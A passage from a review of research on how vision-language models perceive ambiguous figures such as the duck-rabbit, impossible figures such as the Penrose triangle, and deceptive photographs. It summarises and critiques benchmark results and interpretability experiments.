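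### New figures that models cannot remember

Ullman used an ordinary duck to test whether models had memorised an answer to the duck-rabbit. Takatsuki and colleagues instead used an image generator to make 100 new pictures meant to look like a duck's head in one orientation and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. They had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, name the animal five times in each orientation. They kept the 50 pictures that it called a duck or similar bird at least four times out of five in one orientation and a rabbit at least four times out of five in the other.

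Each new figure had three controls in the same style: a duck and a rabbit side by side, the duck alone, and the rabbit alone. The researchers also used the *Harper's Weekly* duck-rabbit. None of their models identified it as an illusion when asked to describe it, so a memorised answer is less likely here than in tests of the leading models.

The main tests used five versions of LLaVA with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and four other small open models served as a check. The prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word". The researchers started the answer with "I see a" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. This avoids the problem with repeated answers, because a 20% probability for "rabbit" is visible even if the model would nearly always write "duck".

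All five LLaVA models favoured the duck when the classic duck-rabbit figure was upright, but turning it slightly made the rabbit more likely. The preference changed at a clear angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 new figures, depending on the model. Rotating the pictures of a duck beside a rabbit produced no such change, so the effect wasn't just a general preference for different words at different angles.

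They also moved a small red circle across the classic figure. A circle near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely, and one near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely. This roughly matched where people looked when they reported each animal in a study by Hsu and Chen (2025). But all five LLaVA models have the same kind of CLIP encoder, which earlier work had shown to respond to red circles. Of the four other models, two shifted towards the rabbit when the circle was near its mouth, and the other two had no clear pattern. The resemblance to human eye movements may therefore be due to that encoder rather than a general property of VLMs.

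Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, offer a more exact way to find where one reading gives way to the other. They mixed an image generator's encodings of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions and produced 300 pictures. If α is the rabbit's share of the mixture, the probability of the answer "rabbit" roughly follows the curve

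P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − α₀)))

where α₀ is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely and β measures how sharply the answer changes around it. Hu and colleagues compared people with eight image classifiers, networks that choose from a fixed list of labels. The classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a smaller share of rabbit than people did, and most of them switched more sharply. People's boundary was closer to an even mixture. That isn't necessarily more correct, because an even mixture of two phrases need not produce a picture that looks half like each animal. The study included no VLMs, but the same pictures and curves would work for them.

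### Verbal cues

Next, Takatsuki and colleagues added hints to the question. Some gave a first letter, such as "It starts with 'r'", and others gave a related fact or idea, such as "It's terrestrial" or "It's Easter". Both kinds moved the answers towards the animal the hint suggested, and the first-letter hints had the stronger effect.

The model might simply have been completing the hint, so the hints were also tested on pictures showing only one animal. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the letter hints raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 23% and 43% for the new ambiguous figures, but left it at 3% to 5% when the picture showed only the other animal. On pictures of a rabbit alone, the letter "d" made "rabbit" less likely, but the probability shifted mainly to other animals beginning with that letter, such as deer, dogs and donkeys. The hints therefore favoured the suggested animal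 mainly when the picture supported that reading.

However, hints seem to work partly through word association rather than meaning, since "It's not Easter" did not reverse the shift towards the rabbit that "It's Easter" caused. Models also differed in how strongly they responded to hints. For SmolVLM, one of the four models outside the LLaVA family, the strongest letter hint changed the probability of "rabbit" by less than one percentage point, compared with roughly 10 to 40 points in the others.

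### One animal or two

To test whether the models would report both readings, the researchers followed the eight most likely continuations of each answer and separately added up the probabilities of those that named one animal and those that named several. They also asked the models how many objects were in the picture. The table shows the results for the five LLaVA models, in per cent. The first four columns of numbers give the share of answers that named more than one animal, and the last gives the probability of answering "1" when asked to count the objects in the Raven–Bear figure.

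| Model | Duck-rabbit | New figures | Duck beside rabbit | Raven–Bear | Raven–Bear counted as "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7 | 12 | 98 | 51 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0 | 3 | 99 | 43 | 35 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0 | 0 | 99 | 45 | 60 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 94 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 84 |

The models almost always named only one animal for an ambiguous figure, even at the angle where the two readings were about equally likely. They named both when an image contained two animals, so the words "I see a" did not prevent them from naming more than one.

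Takatsuki and colleagues compare this with the human limit to one reading at a time. The models' answers do resemble people's, but the question would produce that resemblance even if the models had no such limit. It asks for a list of every animal, and the duck-rabbit contains one head, so "duck, rabbit" would be a strange answer. A person who knew both readings well might also name just one, or answer "a duck or a rabbit". The object counts fit this explanation. All five models counted one object in the duck-rabbit and the new figures with a probability of at least 88%, and two objects in the controls with a probability of at least 87%.

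The Raven–Bear figure helps test the link with counting because its light and dark areas can each form an animal, which makes it easier to see as two things. Three models were less inclined to count one object in it, and they named both animals in 43% to 51% of their answers. The two models that firmly counted one object always named only one animal. Five models and one extra figure are a small basis for a correlation, but the pattern supports the idea that a model names one animal because it has encoded one object.

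The researchers then replaced the models' encoding of one position in an ambiguous figure with the encoding of the same position in a matching picture of two animals. At a few positions, this made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and" instead of a full stop. Most of these were not the positions with the strongest evidence for a bird or a rabbit, so some of the information about number seems to be separate from the information about species. Counting can't fully explain the use of "and", because in Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, changing some positions made "and" more likely while hardly affecting the count.

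Telling the models "There are two animals" raised the share of answers naming more than one animal to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models and to between 13% and 19% in several others, but hardly changed it in three models outside the LLaVA family. Some models therefore name one animal by default but can name more when told that there are two.

### How cues reach the answer

The same study traced both readings through LLaVA-1.5-7B using the logit lens, which shows the word the model would write from the numbers at a given image position. Some parts of the duck-rabbit gave "bird" and others gave "rabbit". When the researchers set the numbers at one animal's positions to zero, the probability of that animal fell almost to zero. Both readings were therefore present in the language model's input, and the answer depended on them.

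Rotating the picture and adding the red circle both changed how many positions favoured each animal, and the answer broadly followed that balance. Visual cues therefore seem to work by changing the evidence from the encoder.

Verbal cues can't work this way, because the encoder in these models receives only the picture. Takatsuki and colleagues expected the cues to redirect the language model's attention instead. To compute attention, the model compares a query at each text position with a key at each image position, and draws information mostly from the image positions that match best. A hint about ducks might change the queries so that they match the bill better than the ears.

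To test this, the team ran the model once with a useful hint, such as "It starts with 'd'", and once with a useless one, such as "It starts with 'x'". They then repeated the first run using the queries to the image from the second. If the hint worked by redirecting attention, this swap should have removed most of its effect, but it removed only about 3%. The hint's influence passed from the words of the hint to the last position in the text, mostly between layers 15 and 20. The team found similar results in the other two models where they could run this test.

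This is good evidence against the attention explanation for letter hints. It is weaker evidence about hints such as "It's Easter", because a first letter is information about the word to write and may naturally take effect where the model chooses words. Pylyshyn's account of human vision allows knowledge to act by directing attention or by affecting later judgement. On that account, the letter hints would act almost entirely by affecting later judgement.

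### Neutral and forced questions

Agate started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction in *Philosophical Investigations* between seeing a picture and seeing it *as* something. A viewer who sees the duck-rabbit change from a duck to a rabbit knows that the drawing is still the same. Agate asked where a VLM settles on one of the two readings.

The study used LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and 83 images: the 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues, 53 from AmbiBench, and a newly drawn Necker cube. The model described each image 40 times in response to neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?" It clearly favoured one reading for 38 images. For ten others, at least 95% of its descriptions did not specify either reading. For example, it described a Necker cube as a line drawing of a cube without saying which way the cube faced.

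Agate then gave the model a forced choice for those ten images, such as "Is this a cube viewed from above or from below?" The model chose a reading for all of them. Its answers split about evenly for three images, all Necker cubes, and at least 70 to 30 for the other seven.

Agate concludes that the model had information about both readings but did not report it under the neutral prompt. The forced choice is weak evidence for this because the question supplies the two answers. A model with no information about the cube's direction could also split evenly by guessing. The uneven splits could come from a preference for one of the words or for whichever option came first, and Takatsuki and colleagues found that option order affected some of the models they tested. Asking the same questions about pictures that support neither reading would show how much of the split comes from the question.

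The comparison with Wittgenstein has a similar weakness. Someone who sees a Necker cube from above may still call it "a cube" when asked what is in the picture, because that answers the question. One prompt calls for a more specific answer than the other, so a difference between the answers need not reflect a difference between seeing and seeing-as. Agate claims only that the prompts separate two kinds of report, not that the model has visual experiences.

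### Both readings in the encoder

Agate's evidence from inside the model doesn't depend on the forced question. Single numbers in the encoder's list for a patch rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list, h, from a small selection of building blocks:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers called a feature, and each a is how active that feature is in the patch. "Sparse" means nearly all the a values are zero. Agate's autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which only 32 could be active in any one patch. It accounted for 93% of the variation in the encoder's numbers. Because so few features are active at once, many of them respond to something people can recognise, such as a particular kind of animal.

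For each pair of readings, Agate collected unambiguous pictures, such as ordinary ducks and ordinary rabbits, and found 15 features that responded to each reading. A reading counted as active in an ambiguous figure if its 15 features were, on average, more active than their median level in pictures of the opposite reading. For example, the rabbit features had to be more active than in a typical duck picture.

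| Figure | Images | Both readings active |
|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 | 12 |
| Necker cube | 14 | 13 |
| Young/old woman | 8 | 7 |
| Hidden face | 15 | 10 |
| Face/vase | 16 | 7 |
| Schroeder stairs (seen from above or below) | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 69 | 50 |

The total of 50 out of 69 (72%) is weaker evidence that the encoder usually keeps both readings than it looks, because the threshold is low. The threshold for the rabbit features is their median in ordinary duck pictures, so they exceed it in up to half of those pictures. The duck features are nearly always active there too, so up to half of the plain ducks would also count as having both readings active. Against that baseline, the results for the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and the young/old woman are still convincing, but the result for the face/vase is no better than chance.

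Some features may also respond to style, because Agate generated the ordinary ducks and rabbits in ponds and fields, whereas the classic ambiguous figures are mostly drawings. A comparison with randomly chosen features would help to check this, and Agate acknowledges that the study lacks one. Takatsuki and colleagues independently support the finding for the duck-rabbit. They found both animals in LLaVA's image positions and showed that erasing either one changed the answer.

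### Steering towards the other reading

If a model's encoder contains both readings, strengthening the weaker one might change the description. Agate tested this with a steering vector, as Golovanevsky and colleagues had done, but added it inside the encoder rather than the language model. The vector, v, was the average of the 15 features for one reading, and each patch's numbers h became

h + αv

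where α set the strength, from 0.5 to 16. The model wrote one description of each image at each strength. Agate accepted a result only if the steering had not made the wording much less natural by the model's own probabilities.

Without steering, 11 of the 12 descriptions of the duck-rabbit named a duck. With the strongest steering towards the rabbit, 4 of 12 named a rabbit (the 33% that the paper reports). The weakest steering gave 2 of 12, so a 32-fold increase in strength added only two such descriptions. Each image was described only once, and descriptions vary randomly, so a difference of two could easily be chance.

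The results for ten hidden-face pictures were also mixed. Steering towards the face raised the share of descriptions that mentioned it from 30% to 60%, but steering towards the background left the share that mentioned the background unchanged at 50%.

For seven pictures of the young/old woman, no steered description said whether she was young or old. Steering did change other details. At the highest strength, for instance, one description mentioned exaggerated eyelashes and a large hair accessory. Agate concludes that the encoder represents both readings, that the steering reaches the language model, and that the language model determines whether the description settles on one.

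A simpler explanation for the young/old result is that the model has no need to mention the woman's age, because "a drawing of a woman" is a complete and true description under either reading. We can't tell whether the steering failed to change the model's reading or changed the reading but not the description unless we know how often this model mentions age when it describes an ordinary picture of a young or old woman. Steering the model and then asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" would be a better test.

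The paper also labels these figures inconsistently. The abstract and the steering section call them "force-balanced", meaning that the forced choice splits about evenly, while the encoder section calls them "force-dominant", meaning a split of at least 70 to 30. The second label fits the data, because four young/old pictures were among the seven figures with uneven splits and all three with even splits were Necker cubes. The mistake affects the argument because Agate presents the steering experiment as covering one group of figures for each pattern of behaviour, but the experiment included no Necker cubes and therefore no figures with even splits.

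### Small open models and current ones

The internal evidence on the duck-rabbit comes entirely from LLaVA models with at most 13 billion parameters, all of which use a CLIP encoder. Agate studied only one of these models, with one autoencoder. Even within this family, the models gave different answers about whether the Raven–Bear contained one animal or two, so how one small model settles on a reading is a poor guide to how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra does.

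Some of the behaviour is more likely to carry over. Rotation changed the preferred animal in all nine models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested, and all nine usually named a single animal for the new figures. GPT-5-nano, a newer commercial model used to select the pictures, reliably named a duck in one orientation and a rabbit in the other for 50 of the 100 candidates. This is a little evidence that its reading also depends on orientation, at least over a quarter turn.

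Current models are most likely to differ from the small LLaVA models on famous figures. The LLaVA models did not identify the duck-rabbit as an illusion, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 can name several well-known illusions and may also recognise this one and recall that it has two readings. A model that did so would report both readings, which would look like sensitivity to ambiguity even if it had processed the drawing no differently from LLaVA. Testing models on newly generated figures, together with pictures of two separate animals, would distinguish recall from sensitivity to the picture. Outside researchers could run this test on any model the public can use, because it needs only the models' answers.

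## Impossible figures

Viewers can't read an impossible figure as a solid object, though they can read the Necker cube as one in two ways. The best-known example of an impossible figure is the Penrose triangle, in which three square bars seem to join at right angles into a closed triangle. The Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew a version in 1934, and Lionel and Roger Penrose published the familiar one in 1958. The Penroses wrote that each part is acceptable as a picture of a solid object, but "false connexions of the parts" make the whole impossible (quoted in *The six blinds and the elephant*, 2023).

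### Adding up the depths

Call the corners of the triangle A, B and C, and suppose that each bar leads one unit further away from the viewer. If A is at depth 0, then B is at depth 1 and C is at depth 2. The third bar runs from C back to A and also goes one unit deeper, so it arrives at depth 3. The trip round the triangle has changed the depth by

1 + 1 + 1 = 3

but A can't be at depth 0 and depth 3 at once. On a rigid object, the changes round any closed loop add up to zero, because the trip ends where it started. An ordinary triangular frame might have changes of 1, 1 and −2. Moving the whole Penrose triangle nearer or further away doesn't help, since that changes every depth by the same amount and leaves the gap of three units.

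Dodik, Yu and colleagues, in *Meschers* (2025), store impossible objects on a computer by recording the change in depth along each edge instead of a depth for each corner, so the changes around a loop don't have to add up to zero. They also point out that if you cover one corner of an impossible object, the rest starts to look possible. With that corner hidden, nothing in the picture requires the two loose ends to meet. No single corner contains the error, so a viewer can find it only by combining information from the whole loop. Roger Penrose's *On the Cohomology of Impossible Figures* (1992) expressed this in terms of cohomology, a branch of mathematics that describes how pieces can fit their neighbours and still fail to fit together as a whole.

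Some figures, such as Penrose's ring of seven staircases, are impossible for a reason other than depth. A viewer can read each staircase in two ways, but neighbouring staircases must take opposite readings, and an odd number of staircases can't alternate all the way round. *Impossible by Degrees* (Ghrist and Ghrist, 2026) compares this to a ring of gears in which each gear must turn the opposite way to its neighbours, so the ring turns only if the number of gears is even.

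Answering "impossible" also means assuming that bars that look joined really are. Scientific American's *Sculpting the Impossible* describes objects sculptors have built that look like a Penrose triangle from one spot, so a photograph of an "impossible" object may show a real one.

### Recognising the figure without checking it

A model that recognises the Penrose triangle can call it impossible without examining how its sides join. The equivalent of a fake illusion here is a possible object that resembles a famous impossible one, such as Ullman's elephant with ordinary legs or a triangular frame seen at an angle. Without these objects, a test can't detect a model that always answers "impossible".

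A fair test therefore needs new impossible drawings, which have no name for a model to recall, and possible drawings that look almost the same. One way to make such pairs is to change the number of staircases in Penrose's ring, because six or eight would make a possible figure. But those pairs would also test counting, which many models do badly. Pairs of frames that differ at a single join would avoid that problem.

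### IllusionVQA

Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues came closest to such a test in *IllusionVQA* (2024). They collected more than 3,500 pictures from websites about optical illusions and checked them by hand. They asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, to describe the pictures, and dropped those it described correctly. They kept pictures it described only partly correctly, such as an impossible cube that it identified as a Necker cube. This filter probably removed many famous figures, so correct answers are less likely to come from memory, but it also makes GPT-4V look worse than it would on an ordinary sample.

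The 374 remaining pictures fall into twelve categories, the largest being impossible objects. In the comprehension task, the model chose one of three to six answers to a question such as "What is unusual about this image?" The wrong answers included likely misreadings of the picture and mistaken descriptions written by other models. Three students answered the same questions, and the human score is based on their majority vote.

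The researchers tested the larger models with and without four worked examples in the prompt, one from each of the four most common categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which they added in July 2024.

| Category | Questions | GPT-4V | GPT-4V, examples | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible objects | 134 | 55 | 59 | 63 | 62 | 99 |
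| Confusing real scenes | 64 | 58 | 55 | 64 | 58 | 98 |
| Size | 46 | 59 | 70 | 46 | 93 | 63 |
| Hidden objects | 45 | 51 | 47 | 67 | 49 | 100 |
| Deceptive designs | 37 | 70 | 73 | 73 | 78 | 95 |
| Angle | 26 | 69 | 85 | 50 | 81 | 85 |
| Colour | 23 | 70 | 83 | 52 | 78 | 61 |
| Edited scenes | 21 | 71 | 81 | 81 | 86 | 100 |
| Pictures that change when inverted | 7 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 43 | 100 |
| Figure and background | 7 | 57 | 86 | 86 | 71 | 100 |
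| Circles that look like spirals | 6 | 50 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 67 |
| Miscellaneous | 19 | 42 | 42 | 53 | 53 | 89 |
| All | 435 | 59 | 63 | 63 | 67 | 91 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models on impossible objects, at 65%, but this was 34 points below the human score. Giving it worked examples lowered its score on these objects to 63% but raised its overall score from 59% to 66%.

The examples helped mainly with the classical illusions. GPT-4o gained 36 correct answers on size, angle and colour, and lost 14 across the other nine categories. For most size illusions, the correct answer is that the two things are the same size, so one example may be enough to show a model what kind of answer to give. An example of one impossible object helps much less with the next, because the model has to choose the right description of a different drawing.

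Every picture in the impossible category shows something impossible, so a model could improve its score by favouring answers that mention impossibility. The localisation task avoids this weakness. Shahgir and colleagues took 40 diagrams of impossible objects and 20 of ordinary ones, grouped those that looked alike, and placed two diagrams side by side in each of 1,000 images. The model had to say whether the left object, the right object, both or neither was impossible. Each answer was correct for 250 images, so guessing would score 25%.

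| Model | No examples | Four examples | Four examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 40.0% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 43.5% | 41.8% | 33.9% |

Three smaller open models scored between 24% and 28%, while people made no mistakes on a sample of 200 images. To check whether the format was the problem, the researchers replaced the diagrams with sports cars and asked which car was a given brand. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro were right every time, which rules out a failure to understand the layout, though a model can identify a car's brand by recognition alone.

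An answer is correct only if the model judges both diagrams correctly. If its errors on the two are independent, a score of 49.7% means it judges a single diagram correctly about 70% of the time (0.705 × 0.705 = 0.497), compared with 50% for guessing.

The worked reasoning in the prompt may not have been detailed enough to help much. It identified each object and labeled it possible or impossible, without showing how to follow the bars and check the joins. The models also did not use the examples reliably. When the researchers asked about the same images used as examples, with the answers still in the prompt, both models got some wrong.

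### Scores for later models

There appear to be no published IllusionVQA scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 questions about illusions and anomalies. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to more than 20 models, all available by November 2025. The benchmark's category of geometric and spatial illusions includes the Penrose triangle, with questions such as "Can the figure shown in the image exist in the real three-dimensional world?"

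OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97.2% in this category, close to the human score of 98.8%. GPT-5-mini scored 95.2%, Claude Opus 4.1 about 76%, and Gemini 3 Pro between 81% and 90%, depending on how the researchers extracted its answers. The category also includes the café wall and other classical illusions, and Hou and colleagues give no separate score for impossible figures, so a high score here doesn't show that a model handles them well.

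They also asked GPT-4 Turbo the questions without the pictures. It scored 61.1%, about twice the 29.6% expected from guessing, so many of the answers can be guessed from the wording. For example, people rarely ask whether a figure could exist unless it is impossible. The researchers tried to prevent shortcuts by randomly switching between "Is X true?" and "Is X false?" Like VI-Probe's opposite questions, this can't detect a model that always makes the same judgement, in this case "impossible". Including similar-looking figures that are possible would detect it, but the researchers don't describe a set of them.

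o4-mini's scores add to the doubt. Its two best categories, impossible figures and motion illusions, are also the two where the model that was given no pictures did best. When o4-mini had to find the odd item in a repetitive pattern, where the question's wording can't reveal the answer, it scored 26.8%, barely above chance.

No study seems to have tested current models on new impossible drawings paired with possible ones, so we do not know how well the models check the geometry of such drawings.

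### An impossible object between two views

In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (April 2026) test a related ability with pictures that have no well-known answer. They started with three views of the same computer-generated room, with only the camera moving between them. They chose an object visible in all three, such as a chair, erased it from the second view, filled in the background, and pasted in the chair as it looked from the third view. The first view and the edited second view can't both show the same still room, because the chair has turned in a way that the camera's movement doesn't explain.

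Letters mark the objects in the first view, and the model has to name the one that doesn't fit. The researchers generated more than 10,000 pairs and kept 615 after checking them by hand. People named the right object in 84.8% of these pairs. The best model, GPT-5, scored 34.2%, and guessing would score 7.9%. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 31.4% at the medium setting and 30.2% at the high one.

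A program made the pairs from ordinary furniture, so there is no familiar figure to recognise and no standard answer to recall. As with the Penrose triangle, the error usually lies in how the parts fit together. Some pasted objects look odd on their own, such as a chair with two legs off the floor, but GPT-5 found these only slightly more often. It found 35.3% of the objects in physically implausible poses and 30.4% of the others.

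The pasting could have left visible marks, so the researchers ran two controls. In one, they cut out the object and pasted the same view of it back, which would leave any marks without creating an inconsistency. In the other, they left the second view unedited. An answer counted as "correct" if it named the object altered in the main test.

| Model | Inconsistent object | Pasted back unchanged | Unedited view | Gain over unedited |
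|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 24.7% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 4.0 |

Marks left by the pasting made almost no difference. But all four models beat chance even when nothing was wrong with the picture, probably because the researchers chose fairly large objects visible in every view, and the models tend to name such objects anyway. The last column is therefore a better measure of whether a model noticed the inconsistency. By that measure, GPT-5 is far ahead of Qwen3-VL 8B, although their raw scores differ by less than seven points.

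The same tendency complicates the finding that accuracy depends on the type of object. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 67% when the altered object was a lamp and 0% when it was a table. Khangaonkar and colleagues take such differences as a sign of brittle 3D understanding, but the model may simply name lamps often and tables rarely. Distinguishing between these explanations would require separate controls for each type of object.

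After training on these pairs, Qwen3-VL 4B's score rose from 24.7% to 69.2% on rooms it had never seen. It also improved by about two points on three other tests of depth and viewpoint, so it may have learned something general about 3D scenes. But training on thousands of pasted objects could also have taught it to spot pasting marks that it previously ignored. The much larger gain on the task itself is consistent with this, and the controls for pasting marks don't rule it out because they used only models that hadn't been trained on the pairs.

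## Deceptive photographs and hidden pictures

A photograph of a possible scene can look as strange as an impossible drawing. In one common holiday picture, a golf ball close to the lens looks enormous, and a man far behind it seems to hold it in his hand. The picture is unedited, and the ball does cover that much of the image, but the viewer misjudges where the ball is and how big it is.

### How a camera loses depth

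A camera records the direction that light comes from but not the distance it has travelled. An object of size S at distance d from the lens covers a length of

h = f × S / d

in the image, where f depends on the camera. Suppose the golf ball is 4.3 cm wide and 30 cm from the lens, so that S/d is 0.143. A man 1.8 m tall who stands 10 m away has an S/d of 0.18, so the ball looks about four fifths as tall as he does. A ball 1.43 m wide at the man's distance would have exactly the same outline.

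Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in the paper on IllusionBench+, attribute illusions in real scenes to this loss of depth. Someone standing beside the photographer would not be fooled, because people judge depth by combining the views from their two eyes and by moving their heads. With a photograph, they have to rely on cues in the picture. Several cues could settle the case of the golf ball:

- Overlap: the near ball can hide the man's hand, but his fingers can't hide any part of the ball. One finger across the front of it would rule out the trick.
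- Shadow: a ball 1.4 m wide would cast a large shadow on the man or on the ground near him.
- Focus: a lens focuses at one distance, so either the ball or the man often looks blurred. Phone cameras keep more of the scene sharp, so equal sharpness tells us little.
- Support: a thread, a tee or somebody else's fingertips at the edge of the ball would show what really holds it up.
- Known size: golf balls are small, and few people could hold up one as wide as a dining table.

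Prior knowledge of a golf ball's size leads to the right answer here, whereas the usual answer was wrong in the tests with blue bananas and five-legged dogs. A model that always assumed an ordinary scene would therefore do well without checking anything. Only the other cues would reveal a golf ball that really had been built at giant size.

### Photographs with an edited partner

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *BLINK-Twice*, collected 345 misleading images from the internet and sorted them into seven kinds.

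| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Visual misleading | A swan's head in a pipe looks like a splash of water |
| Visual dislocation | The tree behind a man looks like a huge head of hair |
| Art illusion | A boy standing on a flat painting seems to surf on waves |
| Visual occlusion | A dog in front of a man's face looks like a mask |
| Forced perspective | A distant man seems to hold a giant golf ball |
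| Physical illusion | Water bends the light, so a man's head looks detached |
| Motion illusion | A kitten caught in mid-leap seems to float |

Most of these work because a photograph loses depth. The tree is metres behind the man but appears in the same part of the image as his hair, and the painted waves are flat but reflect the same pattern of light to the camera as real waves would.

To stop models from relying on common sense, the team paired 103 of the photographs with edited versions. One original shows hands that seem to hold a hamburger but don't. GPT-4o edited the picture to put a real hamburger in the hands, which changed the correct answer to "Are the hands holding a hamburger?" from "no" to "yes".

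Every picture has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Ye and colleagues tested 20 models and measured how often each correctly answered both questions about a picture, and how often it correctly answered all four questions about a pair of pictures. The table gives these percentages for six of the models.

| Model | "No" questions | "Yes" questions | Both for a picture | All four for a pair | Reasoning score |
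|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9 | 60.0 | 47.0 | 26.9 | 58.4 |
| o1 | 71.0 | 50.3 | 39.2 | 18.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 61.6 | 52.3 | 35.1 | 19.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 63.1 | 52.3 | 35.3 | 15.8 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 71.7 | 27.4 | 18.9 | 10.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.0 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 52.6 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 6.25 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but got all four questions right for only about a quarter of the pairs. Nine of the 20 models did worse than guessing at getting both questions about a picture right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most extreme case, answered "no" to about three quarters of all questions, so its low score reflects that tendency more than what it could see.

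The reasoning score is meant to assess how models reach their answers. For each original photograph, GPT-4o wrote a five-step model solution, from the first impression to the final answer, and people checked it. Each tested model's reasoning then earned one point for finding the telling details and one for working out the true scene. On one picture, for example, some models answered correctly but earned only one of the two points because they overlooked the distant vehicles that show where the ground really is.

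Most models' reasoning scores were lower than their accuracy on the "no" questions, and Ye and colleagues suggest that some correct answers were guesses. A habit of answering "no" would also raise accuracy on those questions. GPT-4o's first place in reasoning is suspect because GPT-4o drafted the solutions and graded the models against them.

### Longer reasoning and a second look

Ye and colleagues found that models trained to reason mostly did better than similar models that weren't. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of correct answers rose from 41.4% to 50.2%, which is about the level of guessing. QVQ-72B scored 57.5%, against 49.1% for its base model. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by less than two points, and there was no improvement for one of the two MM-Eureka models, whose extra training was mainly in mathematics.

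The improvement doesn't seem to come from answer length itself. QVQ's answers averaged more than 950 tokens and often raised doubts about a conclusion that was already correct. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged about 120 tokens per answer and scored 57.8%.

The team also showed some models the picture twice in one conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen2-VL-72B improved noticeably, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained little. In one example, Gemini detected a raised phone only on the second viewing. If the encoder works in the usual way, it produces the same numbers both times. But the language model usually processes the first copy before the question and the second copy after it, so it may extract different details from each. The extra turn might have helped even without the second picture, and a text-only second turn would test this.

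OpenAI's o3 crops or enlarges parts of the image while it reasons. An enlarged crop can give the encoder detail that was lost when the whole image was shrunk, which repeating the picture cannot do.

### Real scenes and altered classics

IllusionBench+ has more photographs than BLINK-Twice but no matched pairs. Its 1,051 images include 597 real-scene illusions, such as a man who seems to drink from a giant beer can that another person is holding near the lens. Annotators wrote at least two true-or-false and three multiple-choice questions for every image. Each image also has a description of the scene and the cause of any illusion. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the twelve models on the true-or-false questions.

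| Type of image | Number | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen-VL-Max | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic illusions | 164 | 76.5 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 91.3 |
| Real-scene illusions | 597 | 80.8 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 90.0 |
| No illusion | 245 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 97.9 |
| Colour-blindness plates | 26 | 76.9 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 100 |
| Trap illusions | 19 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 36.8 | 100 |

These models did better on the real scenes than on the classic figures, but worse than on ordinary pictures. The ordinary pictures show different subjects, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them and the real scenes is due to the illusions. GPT-4o scored about nine points lower than people on the real scenes.

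The trap illusions are fake illusions made by editing classic ones. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did badly on them because it mistook them for the originals. The evidence for this is weak. There are only 19 traps, and four models that answered "True" to nearly everything scored 52.6% on them, higher than GPT-4o.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues label a trap as containing an illusion, although it is just as it looks. A model that mistakes a trap for the classic figure would be marked right about whether it contains an illusion and probably wrong about its content, for a score of 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini scored exactly 50%, which a model would also get by guessing.

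In the multiple-choice results, ten of the twelve models have the same score on traps as on colour-blindness plates, to four decimal places. The two groups contain different numbers of questions, so the matches are almost certainly a copying error.

The human scores come from two people who answered questions about 200 of the images. If the sample had the same proportions as the full set, it contained about four traps. The scores are a reasonable guide to how people do on real scenes, which have over 100 pictures, but a poor guide to how they do on the small categories.

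Zhang and colleagues also asked models to explain any illusion before describing the picture. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's descriptions from 1.29 to 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 2, and Gemini's from 1.03 to 1.20. But after a poor explanation, Gemini's descriptions got 8% worse and those of the open model LLaVA-NeXT got 47% worse, apparently because errors in the explanation carried over into the description.

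### Pictures hidden in a scene

In a hidden picture, the elements of a scene together form a larger shape. The roofs and streets of a village, for instance, might form the outline of an elephant. A model can describe the village accurately but miss the elephant.

Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made more than 32,000 such pictures with an image generator that takes a shape and a scene description as input. Their dataset is also called IllusionBench, but it is separate from IllusionBench+ and contains no classic illusions or deceptive photographs. The shapes are objects, brand logos and simple icons, each in 11 kinds of scene.

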